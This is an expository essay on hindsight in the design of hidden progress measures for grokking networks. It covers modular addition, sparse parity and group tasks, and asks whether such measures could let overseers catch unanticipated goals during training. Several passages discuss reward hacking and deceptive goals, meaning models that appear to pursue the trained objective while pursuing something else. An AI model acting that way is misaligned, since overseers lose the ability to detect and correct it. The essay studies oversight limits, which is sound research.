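# Hindsight bias in the design of hidden progress measures

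## Grokking, progress measures and the hindsight objection

A hidden progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network during training and that changes before the network's behaviour visibly does. The idea grew out of experiments on small networks that seem to learn nothing for a long time and then abruptly solve their task. Researchers who looked inside these networks found that the solution had been building up during the apparent standstill. Such measures could be useful for AI safety because overseers who saw a harmful change building up could stop the run before the change was complete. But researchers designed the best-known measures after they had seen how the run ended and had worked out what the finished network was doing. It is harder to say whether a similar measure could work for a change that nobody expects.

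### Training, checkpoints and grokking

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, a program runs the network on some examples, computes the loss (a number that grows with the network's errors) and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To find out when a change happened, a researcher can either go back to the checkpoints or compute the relevant quantity during the run.

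A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a network with enough weights can store the answers. Researchers therefore test the network on data kept out of training. A network has generalised if it does well on this held-out data, and overfitted if it does well only on its training examples.

Performance on training data and performance on held-out data usually improve more or less together. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described a case where the second took about a thousand times as many training steps as the first. They trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) to fill in the table of a binary operation, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 lies between 4 and 6, so it could learn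 the structure of the arithmetic only from the entries in the table. Half of the table served as training data, and accuracy on that half came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, the network showed very little sign of generalisation until about step 100,000, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Power and colleagues called this pattern, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises abruptly much later, grokking.

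Someone looking at these curves at step 50,000 would have had no reason to expect success. Some of the operations that Power and colleagues tried, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, never led to generalisation within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. On the accuracy curves, such a failure looks much like a run that is about to grok, so telling them apart would require some other measurement.

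Grokking is a somewhat delicate effect. Power and colleagues left out weight decay (which keeps pulling the weights towards zero) and ran ten times their usual number of steps in their main demonstration, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. With larger training sets, the two curves tend to move together. Neel Nanda, reviewing his own work in a comment on Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, calls grokking a fragile, transitional state and thinks it can mislead people about how language models learn. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking beyond arithmetic, on tasks with images, language and molecules. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, point out that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over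 directly to the training of large language models.

### What a progress measure is

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "progress measure" in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a study of networks that learn a parity rule. On this task, the loss usually stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. Training might find the answer by random search, or it might make steady progress that doesn't show in the loss. Barak and colleagues argued for steady progress, which some number computed from the weights should then reveal. They defined a progress measure as a single number that depends on the state of the training algorithm and predicts the time to success.

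Later definitions no longer required a progress measure to predict when the abrupt change would come, and they began to require a mechanism for it to track. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked for metrics that precede the change, vary more smoothly than it does and have a causal link to it, but they acknowledge that they cannot predict its timing "ex ante". The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a progress measure as a scalar, computed from the network's internals, that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, so every progress measure must track a particular mechanism.

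Hidden progress measures have in common that researchers can compute them during training, that they change smoothly, and that they move before the visible change in behaviour. A measure's target is the mechanism, behaviour or goal that its designers built it to track. Its lead time is the training time between its alarm and the visible change.

The information that goes into the measure matters a great deal. Let $w_t$ be the weights at step $t$. A measure is prospective if its designers fixed both the definition and the alarm threshold before anyone knew the outcome, and if its value at step $t$ depends only on the checkpoints so far, $w_0, \dots, w_t$. It is retrospective if its designers defined or tuned it knowing how the run ended and then applied it to the earlier checkpoints.

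The distance $\lVert w_t - w_T \rVert$ between the current weights and the final ones is a trivial example of a measure that depends on hindsight. It tends to shrink over a run, often well before the behaviour changes, and it reaches zero at the end whatever the network has learned. It is worthless as a warning because nobody can compute it until the run is over. Real progress measures are far more informative, but any measure that uses information from $w_T$ succeeds partly because of that information. This includes restricted loss and excluded loss, the two main measures of Nanda and colleagues, which depend on components that the team had identified in the finished network.

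### The hope for oversight

The changes that worry safety researchers are not better arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues open with reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They cite a result by Pan and colleagues that a 30% increase in a model's parameter count can be enough to bring it on. (That is a jump across models of different sizes, and not across the checkpoints of one run, so it illustrates the worry better than it supports the remedy.)

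A deceptive goal would be worse. It is a learned disposition to appear to pursue the trained objective while pursuing something else when circumstances allow. Behavioural tests are weak against it because behaving well under test is part of the disposition. But if every important change inside a network is gradual and leaves a measurable trace, overseers could compare successive checkpoints and notice a bad goal while it is still forming, without waiting for the network to act on it.

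Some evidence suggests that internal changes can precede changes in behaviour in language models too. Barez and colleagues describe one study in which attention patterns that follow syntax appeared before scores on a grammar benchmark rose, and another in which the circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before a rapid improvement. Both cases concern abilities that researchers already knew how to test for, but the hope is that oversight will also detect goals that nobody has thought to test for.

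### The objection

The doubt about that extension fits into a short argument.

1. Researchers derived the known progress measures from the finished mechanism: they trained a network to the end, worked out how it solved the task, and defined the measure in terms of that solution.
2. A goal that nobody anticipates supplies no such mechanism in advance.
3. Therefore the success of the known measures does not show that overseers would catch such a goal while it formed.

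The conclusion is only that the grokking results are no reason to expect a measure to detect the goal; some measure still might. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a measure's success when the mechanism is already known tells us little about what anyone could do without that knowledge. This seems right for a measure that refers explicitly to parts of the finished network. It would be less clearly right if the same quantity turned out to be computable without referring to them.

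The first premise is well supported but has a partial exception. Barez and colleagues write that researchers typically derive progress measures by analyzing the completed mechanism and then evaluate them on earlier checkpoints, and they judge nearly all the early-warning evidence so far to be retrospective. Barak and colleagues instead derived their measure from a theory of how training proceeds on the parity task, so they didn't need to dissect a finished network. The exception is only partial because they did know what the task was.

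The second premise depends on how complete the surprise is. Overseers may not expect a particular goal but still know roughly what deception in general would look like, which would let them name a rough target. They might also find a target in a smaller model that has already developed the same goal. Nanda and colleagues consider a similar approach to emergent behaviour in general, in which researchers who can fully understand only small models could use what they learn to guide the design of measures for parts of a larger model's behaviour. For an unanticipated goal, this would require the small model to have developed the goal too and somebody to have found it there.

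In 2023, Nanda and colleagues also suggested that future research look for progress measures that do not depend on the task, perhaps using many small, well-understood networks as a testing ground. They described their own metrics as specific to small networks on one algorithmic task. A measure is target-agnostic if its definition names no particular mechanism, behaviour or goal. Such a measure would avoid the first premise, so if one worked, the objection would no longer apply to it, and the debate would turn to how well it worked and on what.

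### Three tasks under one word

Part of the trouble is that the word "progress" presupposes a destination. Researchers use the word for at least three purposes, and they know the destination in only some of them.

A retrospective measure is the proper tool for explaining a past transition, because the outcome is known and the question is how the network got there. Nanda and colleagues used one to argue that grokking comes from the gradual strengthening of a mechanism in the weights, not from a sudden leap. They could look for the mechanism's beginnings because they knew its final form.

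Forecasting a named transition requires more. The target is given in advance, and researchers must predict whether and when the change will come. They can take a measure derived from one run, freeze its definition and threshold, and apply it to a new run whose outcome they do not know. The measure is prospective on the new run as long as it uses nothing from that run's final weights. Timing is likely to be harder to predict, and a forecaster who got the mechanism right could still be far off on the date. On one task that Power and colleagues studied, with between 25% and 30% of the table as training data, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

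Using progress measures for oversight would require detecting a transition that nobody has named in advance. Overseers have only the checkpoints so far, and they want to know whether the model is developing something they would object to. Explaining a past transition helps them very little. Forecasting a known one would help somewhat more, since it would at least show that an internal signal can be reliable ahead of time, but overseers lack the forecaster's knowledge of what to look for.

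Even a working alarm might show only that something changed, not what the change is or whether it matters. Induction heads are an example. These are components of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by looking back to what followed it the last time. Barez and colleagues recount that, in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed in a narrow window of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (units of text), and the overall loss curve showed a small bump in the same window. An observer who had only the bump would have known that something had happened, but would have needed to examine the components to find out what it was.

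Training changes the weights at every step, and presumably most of the changes are harmless or welcome, so a measure that detects change without identifying it could overwhelm its users with alerts about harmless changes. When a measure has a target, its designers have decided in advance what any movement in it means, but it may stay flat while something quite different develops.

### Hindsight in the judge and in the instrument

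The classic psychology experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, found that people who were told how an event had turned out judged the reported outcome more likely than people who were not told. This happened whether or not the outcome was likely, and whether or not the report was true. Knowing the outcome also changed which details of the story seemed relevant. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, average likelihood judgments were about 61% under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions.

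FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the original study, of which one succeeded and two failed. The evidence for hindsight bias in general looks stronger. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe the bias as robust across a wide range of materials and tasks.

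The objection to progress measures would hold even if no researcher had hindsight bias, because it concerns how the measure is defined. A researcher who never overrates how foreseeable an outcome was could still define a measure by the parts of the finished network that turned out to matter. Its formula would then contain information about the outcome, and a colleague halfway through a run of an unfamiliar kind could not use it. Warning the researcher about hindsight would not help. She would need a different measure, or a rule that fixes the measure before the run begins.

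The two problems can occur together. Someone who sees a plot in which an internal measure moves thousands of steps ahead of the visible change may well think that any attentive overseer would have seen it coming. In *Hindsight bias*, a retrospective on his early work, Fischhoff names Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor as a strong influence. The study traced how people blamed a naval commander for missing signals that everyone could pick out afterwards but that had been buried in noise before the attack. Fischhoff also distinguished the bias from the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened. A good retrospective measure is an example of such learning, because the people who built it know more about how that network changed than they did before. But an overseer watching a new run for an unanticipated goal still has to separate the signals from the noise, as the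 commander did.

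## How the modular-addition measures depend on the finished network

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113. Its input is a pair of numbers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. The correct answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. There are $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs. The team trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training used weight decay and lasted 40,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), each of which was a single step on the whole training set.

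The network fitted its training pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. To find out what happened in between, the team first reverse-engineered the finished network.

### Addition as rotation

The finished network performs addition as rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding $b$ to $a$ means starting at $a$ and moving $b$ places around it. A full turn is 113 places and leads back to the start, so the rotation also reduces the sum modulo 113.

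The numbers can also go round the circle in larger jumps. At frequency $k$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each step from $n$ to $n+1$ moves one place round the circle at frequency 1 and 14 places at frequency 14. Frequencies $k$ and $113-k$ give the same circle, so there are 56 different circles.

For each frequency it uses, the network does the following, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for the angles $w_k a$, $w_k b$ and $w_k c$:

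1. The embedding, a table that assigns a list of numbers to each input symbol, supplies the cosine and sine of $A$ and of $B$.
2. The attention layer and the hidden neurons multiply these and combine the products, using the identities
$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B,$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, using
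$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C.$$

The network then adds these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit of $c$, the score from which it computes the probability of that answer. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the logit is highest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 still scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but a third frequency, 52, lowers its total. Adding several frequencies together widens the right answer's lead because only the right answer scores high at all of them.

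Nobody had built this algorithm into the network or told the team to look for it. Nanda and Lieberum say it was new to Nanda, although a friend of his had reached it independently while exploring grokking. The case resembles the one that worries overseers in that training produced a mechanism the people running it had not named beforehand.

### Five numbers from the trained weights

The team found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. In the finished network's embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength. Nanda and Lieberum list them as 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The hidden neurons use all of these except 31, and Nanda and Lieberum do not know why the embedding includes it. Nanda and colleagues call the other five the key frequencies.

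There is strong evidence that these five key frequencies carry the computation. The matrix that leads from the hidden neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. The team also ran ablations, deleting components and measuring the effect on the loss. The loss rose considerably when they deleted any one key frequency from the logits, but fell by 70%, to $7.24 \times 10^{-8}$, when they deleted everything except the key frequencies, so the rest was slightly harmful noise.

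All of this describes the network at the end of training. The team then turned the ablations into measures and applied them to the earlier checkpoints.

### The four measures

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept. For a given checkpoint, the team computed the logits for all 12,769 pairs and wrote them as sums of waves in $a$ and $b$. They kept the constant term and, for each key frequency, the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, set everything else to zero, and computed the loss. Restricted loss falls as the rotation mechanism becomes able to solve the task by itself.

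For excluded loss, the team did the opposite, removing only the key frequencies from the logits and computing the loss on the training pairs. The idea is that memorised answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing a few hardly affects them. A network that gets its training answers from the rotation mechanism does much worse after the same deletion. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the mechanism.

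The Gini coefficient, which economists know as a measure of inequality, here captures how far the network concentrates on a few frequencies. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the strengths of the different frequencies in a weight matrix and $\bar{x}$ is their mean, then

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest absent, it would be $51/56 \approx 0.91$. The team computed it for the embedding and for the matrix that maps neurons to logits.

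The sum of squared weights includes every weight in the network. Weight decay pushes it down, and fitting the data tends to push it up.

Nanda and colleagues used these four curves to divide the run into three phases, which they named memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | goes on falling |
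| Excluded loss | falls with the training loss | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network learned its training pairs without using the key frequencies, so removing those frequencies made little difference. During circuit formation, it gradually shifted from memorised answers to the rotation mechanism. This shift was not visible in the network's performance, because the training loss was already tiny and the memorised solution still interfered with the answers on unseen pairs. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly only in the cleanup phase, after the mechanism had formed, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

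The team also computed accuracy with only the key frequencies left in, and during training it was higher than the full network's accuracy. Someone who had known the five key frequencies at that stage could have used them to extract a more accurate model of addition from a network that still appeared to be failing.

### How much hindsight each one takes

Restricted loss depends most on the finished network. Its definition includes the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which come from the final weights of one run. The team repeated the experiment four times with the same set-up but different random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights). The key frequencies in these runs were: 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51. The first two runs share no key frequencies with the original, and the other two share one each. If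 applied unchanged to the run with key frequencies 40, 44 and 53, the original definition would filter out the mechanism it was meant to track.

For each new run, the team took the key frequencies from that run's finished network, so their procedure could only begin once the run was over. Guessing the frequencies beforehand would be unlikely to work, as there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five out of 56.

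Excluded loss as published has the same dependence, but here it turns out to be avoidable. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues describe a version that names no particular frequencies: compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 and take the largest value. They left out the plots because they looked broadly similar. An observer could compute this version at epoch 5,000 without knowing which frequencies would win, so for excluded loss the five numbers were a convenience. Knowledge of the algorithm is still necessary, because without it there would be no reason to look at frequencies at all. But that knowledge can come from an earlier run. Every network the team trained with weight decay that went on to generalise used some variation of the rotation algorithm, including networks with two layers and networks for other moduli. (Other researchers have since argued that some networks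 solve the same task differently.)

Restricted loss has no equally simple fix, because a single frequency is not enough on its own. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated frequencies in a similar network. With one frequency the network could not do the addition, with two its loss was still considerable, and with three its loss was close to zero. A computer could search all 27,720 possible sets of three on a network this small, but the lowest loss among so many candidates might dip by luck, and the observer would need to allow for that.

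The surviving frequencies may be predictable from the start of training, in which case a forecast could replace hindsight. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength in the embedding and how often it survived training. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest at the start, it survived nearly every time. In ordinary runs, however, strong frequencies did not always survive. A simple classifier based on initial strength and early growth identified which frequencies would survive with 83.8% accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds because typically only three to five do. With a modulus of 59, which the team used in at least one experiment, there are 29 frequencies, so always predicting that a frequency would not survive would be right between 83% and 90% of the time, unless the team had balanced the two groups before testing.

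He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a theoretical reason to expect some predictability. In a two-layer network that starts from small random weights, frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner is the one that starts out strong and whose waves in the two layers are already nearly in step. The information needed to predict the winner may therefore be present at step 0, at least in this simplified setting. Researchers still mostly identify the important frequencies by examining the network itself. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks the frequencies to keep or remove by their power in the network's own first-layer weights, with random frequencies as the control. An overseer with neither a finished network nor a good forecast would also have to choose frequencies at random.

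The Gini coefficient requires no frequencies, only the decision to apply a Fourier transform before measuring concentration. That decision takes less hindsight than naming five frequencies, but it is not trivial, because some lists of values are concentrated when written as waves and look like noise when written in the ordinary way, while for others the reverse is true. Waves are the right choice for modular addition because of the algorithm the network learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other kinds of operation, calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition.

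He et al. used the inverse participation ratio, a close relative of the Gini coefficient, to follow how each neuron comes to specialise in one frequency. They worked out the structure on networks trained with the complete addition table. These networks cannot grok because no pairs remain for testing. They then applied the measure to a separate run that did grok. This is a fairer way to build a measure because the knowledge came from other networks, although the task and the type of network were the same.

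The sum of squared weights needs nothing about the algorithm. Anyone can compute it for any network at any checkpoint, and the only background knowledge it calls on is that weight decay is acting. It is the one measure of the four that somebody could have plotted, and sensibly watched, before anyone had opened up a grokked network. (More refined measures that name no mechanism exist, and they have problems of their own.)

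Apart from their dependence on the finished network, the measures also depend on data outside the training set. To calculate excluded loss, Nanda and Lieberum fitted the strength of the waves to the logits for every pair, including the test pairs. They point out that excluded loss is therefore technically a function of the test data, though they think the training pairs alone would probably be enough. Restricted loss likewise uses a Fourier transform over the complete table of inputs, which is easy with 12,769 inputs but impossible for a language model, which has too many possible inputs to list.

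### Watching the wrong frequency

A simplified case shows what happens when the hindsight is missing. Suppose that the logits at some checkpoint are

$$\alpha\cos(w_{14}(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha$ starts at zero and grows during training. The network uses frequency 14 and nothing else, and $\alpha$ is its progress. The loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, which here works out as

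$$\ln\sum_{d=0}^{112} e^{\alpha(\cos(w_{14}d)-1)}.$$

Restricting the logits to frequency 14 does not change them, because they contain no other frequency, and the restricted loss falls as $\alpha$ grows. If the observer picks frequency 3 instead, the filter removes the only wave present. All 113 candidate answers then have the same logit, each gets a probability of $1/113$, and the loss is $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ at every checkpoint.

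| $\alpha$ | Loss restricted to frequency 14 | Loss restricted to frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 4.73 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 4.73 |
| 100 | 1.51 | 4.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 4.73 |

(The loss in the middle column falls so slowly because of the wrong answers that score 0.998. A real network avoids the problem by using several frequencies.)

A measure that tracks the wrong target gives a flat line. The line would look the same if nothing were happening in the network, so an observer can't tell from it that the target is wrong.

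Excluded loss fails slightly differently. If the observer removes frequency 3 from a network that doesn't use it, the logits don't change, so the excluded loss equals the ordinary training loss. In the real experiment, the two losses were also close during memorisation, when the key frequencies did not yet matter. An observer with the wrong frequency would therefore see the same pattern throughout circuit formation, miss the change, and wrongly think the network was still only memorising.

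In real networks, memorised answers contribute a little at every frequency, and Ding and colleagues found that the losing frequencies start with a signal that then decays to almost nothing. A measure built on frequency 3 would therefore probably fluctuate at first and then fade. This is, if anything, worse than a flat line, because somebody who had feared a mechanism at frequency 3 would see the signal fade and feel reassured.

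Taking the maximum over all 56 frequencies would solve the problem in this example, though it would require 56 calculations per checkpoint. It works because the algorithm leaves only 56 possibilities, which the observer can list. For a goal that nobody has anticipated, the observer has no such list and does not know what kind of thing would be on it.

### Early signals and specific signals

Excluded loss, restricted loss and the sum of squared weights all change direction or start to move during circuit formation, and the test loss drops at about epoch 9,400. An alarm at the start of circuit formation would have given a lead time of about 8,000 epochs. This is an upper limit rather than a measurement, because nobody had set an alarm. Nanda and colleagues drew the phase boundaries after seeing the complete curves, and it is much easier to tell where a curve began to rise after seeing how far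 it rose. Someone monitoring the network during training would have had to choose a threshold, and would have lost some of the 8,000 epochs confirming that the rise was real.

The Gini coefficient rises slowly during circuit formation and sharply only during the cleanup phase, when the test loss is also falling. It therefore adds little as a warning, though it shows clearly what the cleanup consists of.

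Excluded loss is the most convincing of the four when it comes to specificity. In a run without weight decay, the network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, as one would hope if the measure really follows the mechanism. (A network that never forms the mechanism has no key frequencies to look up, so the version that takes the maximum is the natural one to use there.)

The sum of squared weights does badly on the same test. Weights shrink whenever weight decay affects their size more strongly than fitting the data does, whatever the network is learning. They can also grow during grokking. In the experiment of He and colleagues, a two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 75% of the pairs, with twice the weight-decay setting. The size of the weights kept growing while the test loss dropped sharply, and weight decay became the stronger effect only around step 10,000. A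 rule based on the first experiment, "raise the alarm when the weight sum starts to fall", would not have raised the alarm while the network learned to generalise.

The Gini coefficient has a similar weakness. In the original paper, Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in place of weight decay. At moderate dropout settings, these networks grokked too, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings ended between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks with weight decay. Any threshold that suited the weight-decay networks would have missed all of these dropout networks, even though some reached near-perfect accuracy. The researchers suspect that the dropout networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its solution. Both explanations are plausible, but an overseer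 would have needed to think of them beforehand.

The measures that seem to give the best warning are the ones that contain the most information about the mechanism. The two that require less of this information either give a late warning or are easily distorted by a change in the training method. Four measures on one task cannot establish a general law, and the maximum version of excluded loss shows that a measure can sometimes use less hindsight and work almost as well.

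### What the measures were for

The metrics are even more specific to their task than the caveat by Nanda and colleagues might suggest. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that restricted loss on subtraction modulo a prime was significantly worse than the same network's ordinary loss, even though subtraction seems almost the same problem as addition. Some non-key frequencies still mattered to the answer, so keeping only the key ones damaged the computation. A user who applied the measure to subtraction would have underestimated the network's performance.

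To predict in advance when the network would change abruptly, Nanda's team would have needed a notion of criticality, meaning a value of some measure at which the change is about to happen. Finding one is hard because the timing varied even when only the random seed changed. All five of their runs finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each.

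A defender of the paper can reply that the team built the measures to explain grokking, for which hindsight is legitimate. The result also isn't circular, because hindsight did not determine when restricted loss would fall. The fall alone proves very little, since restricted loss starts high in an untrained network and must end low if the team chooses the frequencies that worked at the end of the run. If the network had found the solution by random search, restricted loss should have dropped together with the test loss. It began to fall much earlier, so the team did discover something about how this network learned.

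The reply does not cover prediction. The paper also calls for future work on progress measures that predict when emergent behaviour will occur, but someone making such a prediction at epoch 5,000 of a new run cannot yet look up that run's key frequencies.

An observation that Nanda and Lieberum discuss illustrates the difference. In the finished network, the embedding forms a circle when viewed along the right two directions. The researcher Eric Michaud found that the untrained embedding was already roughly circular along those same directions. Nanda calls this his favourite piece of evidence that training amplifies useful fragments present by chance at the start. It is a good clue to how this network developed. But Ding and colleagues point out that when the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers to add, a random embedding almost certainly contains a perfect circle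 for every frequency, if one picks the right directions. The network Nanda's team trained had 128 dimensions for 113 numbers, so an observer at step 0 could have found all 56 circles in it but could not have told from the circles alone which ones the network would use.

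## When the task is known but the network's solution is not

Researchers might need to analyze a finished network only once, then use the resulting measure on later runs. They might even avoid that first analysis by deriving the measure from a theory of the task. If either approach worked, they could use the measures without hindsight, even if hindsight was how the measures were first found.

Both approaches require researchers to know the task. An overseer who fears an unanticipated goal knows less than that, so success on a known task would not show that the approaches would work for the overseer. Failure would be more informative, because few conditions are more favourable than knowing the right answer to every question the network might face.

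### A measure derived from theory

Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the entries at $k$ fixed positions. Training has to find the set $S$ of these positions from the strings and labels alone. With $n=50$ and $k=3$, there are 19,600 possible sets.

On this task, a guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the labels half the time, no better than a guess with none right. A search by trial and error would therefore show no sign of getting close, but it would sometimes succeed early by luck. But in a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no run succeed near the start. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the random choice of examples.

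Their explanation lies in the gradient, which determines how training moves each weight. Consider a single neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, with all weights starting at 1. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the average gradient for weight $i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x)\; x_i \prod_{j\in S} x_j\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the entries sum to zero or more, and 0 otherwise. If position $i$ belongs to $S$, then $x_i$ occurs twice and cancels, because $x_i^2=1$. That leaves a product of $k-1$ entries. For an irrelevant position, the product has $k+1$ entries.

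The average of $f$ times the product of the entries in a set $T$ is a Fourier coefficient, written $\hat f(T)$. The function $f$ has a Fourier gap of size $\gamma$ at $S$ if

$$|\hat f(S^-)| \ge |\hat f(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ that leaves out one position of $S$ and every set $S^+$ that adds one. With five entries, two of them relevant, the gradient has size 3/16 at the relevant positions and 1/16 at the others, so the gap is 1/8. An accurate estimate of the very first gradient would already show which two positions matter. For longer strings the gap shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and a good enough estimate takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. Ordinary training uses far noisier estimates, but the steady push on the relevant weights accumulates while much of the noise cancels out.

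This theory suggested a measure, the distance covered by whichever weight has moved furthest since the start:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|.$$

Anyone can compute $\rho_t$ during the run from the starting and current weights, without knowing $S$. Barak and colleagues showed that it rises while the loss is still flat and behaves differently when the labels are pure noise.

Interpreting the measure still requires knowing the task. Weights move no matter what a network is learning, so we can read a rising $\rho_t$ as progress only if we have reason to think the labels follow a parity and can compare the curve with what noise would produce. The main theorem on ordinary networks also requires special starting weights and very large batches of examples, although training succeeded in experiments under many other conditions.

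### Taking the method to other tasks

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks, each defined by a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form the group $S_5$, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine the elements of seven groups and asked whether the explanation of modular addition would also apply to other groups.

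In a group, the counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one. The smallest of the six, the sign representation, assigns $+1$ to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and $-1$ to those that take an odd number. The standard representation uses $4\times4$ matrices.

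Chughtai and colleagues proposed that their networks look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c=ab$. The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a special case.

The team reused the method but had to rebuild the measures. They now computed restricted loss by keeping only the part of the hidden neurons' activity that belonged to the key representations, which was 17 of 128 dimensions in the main network. They identified the key representations by comparing the trained network's logits with the scores that each representation predicts. In the main run, the key representations were sign and standard. Across 50 random seeds, these two were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one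 never appeared. The researchers had expected networks to learn simple representations more often than complex ones, but they found at best a loose tendency.

An observer could avoid choosing among the six representations by tracking them all, since the list depends only on the group. In the main run, the standard representation appeared in the logits at around epoch 50,000, well before the test loss dropped after epoch 87,000. But the sign representation had already appeared at around epoch 250, and it can never solve the task because it only separates even rearrangements from odd ones. An alarm triggered by any of the six would have gone off then, tens of thousands of epochs before the useful structure formed.

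### A disputed mechanism

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on $S_5$ and $S_6$ and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

On their account, most neurons sort rearrangements into cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For instance, the rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5 form a coset of the subgroup of 24 that leave object 1 where it is. A typical neuron adds a number that depends only on the coset of the first input to a number that depends only on the coset of the second. In this example, the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to position 5, so if the neuron fires, the combined rearrangement doesn't send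 object 1 there. There are 25 facts of this kind ("object $i$ goes to position $j$"), and together they identify every element of $S_5$.

The evidence for matrix multiplication mostly fits cosets as well. In the standard representation, for example, the trace of a rearrangement's matrix equals the number of objects left in place, minus one. A network that counts how many objects $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position therefore produces the predicted scores, up to a constant, without multiplying any matrices.

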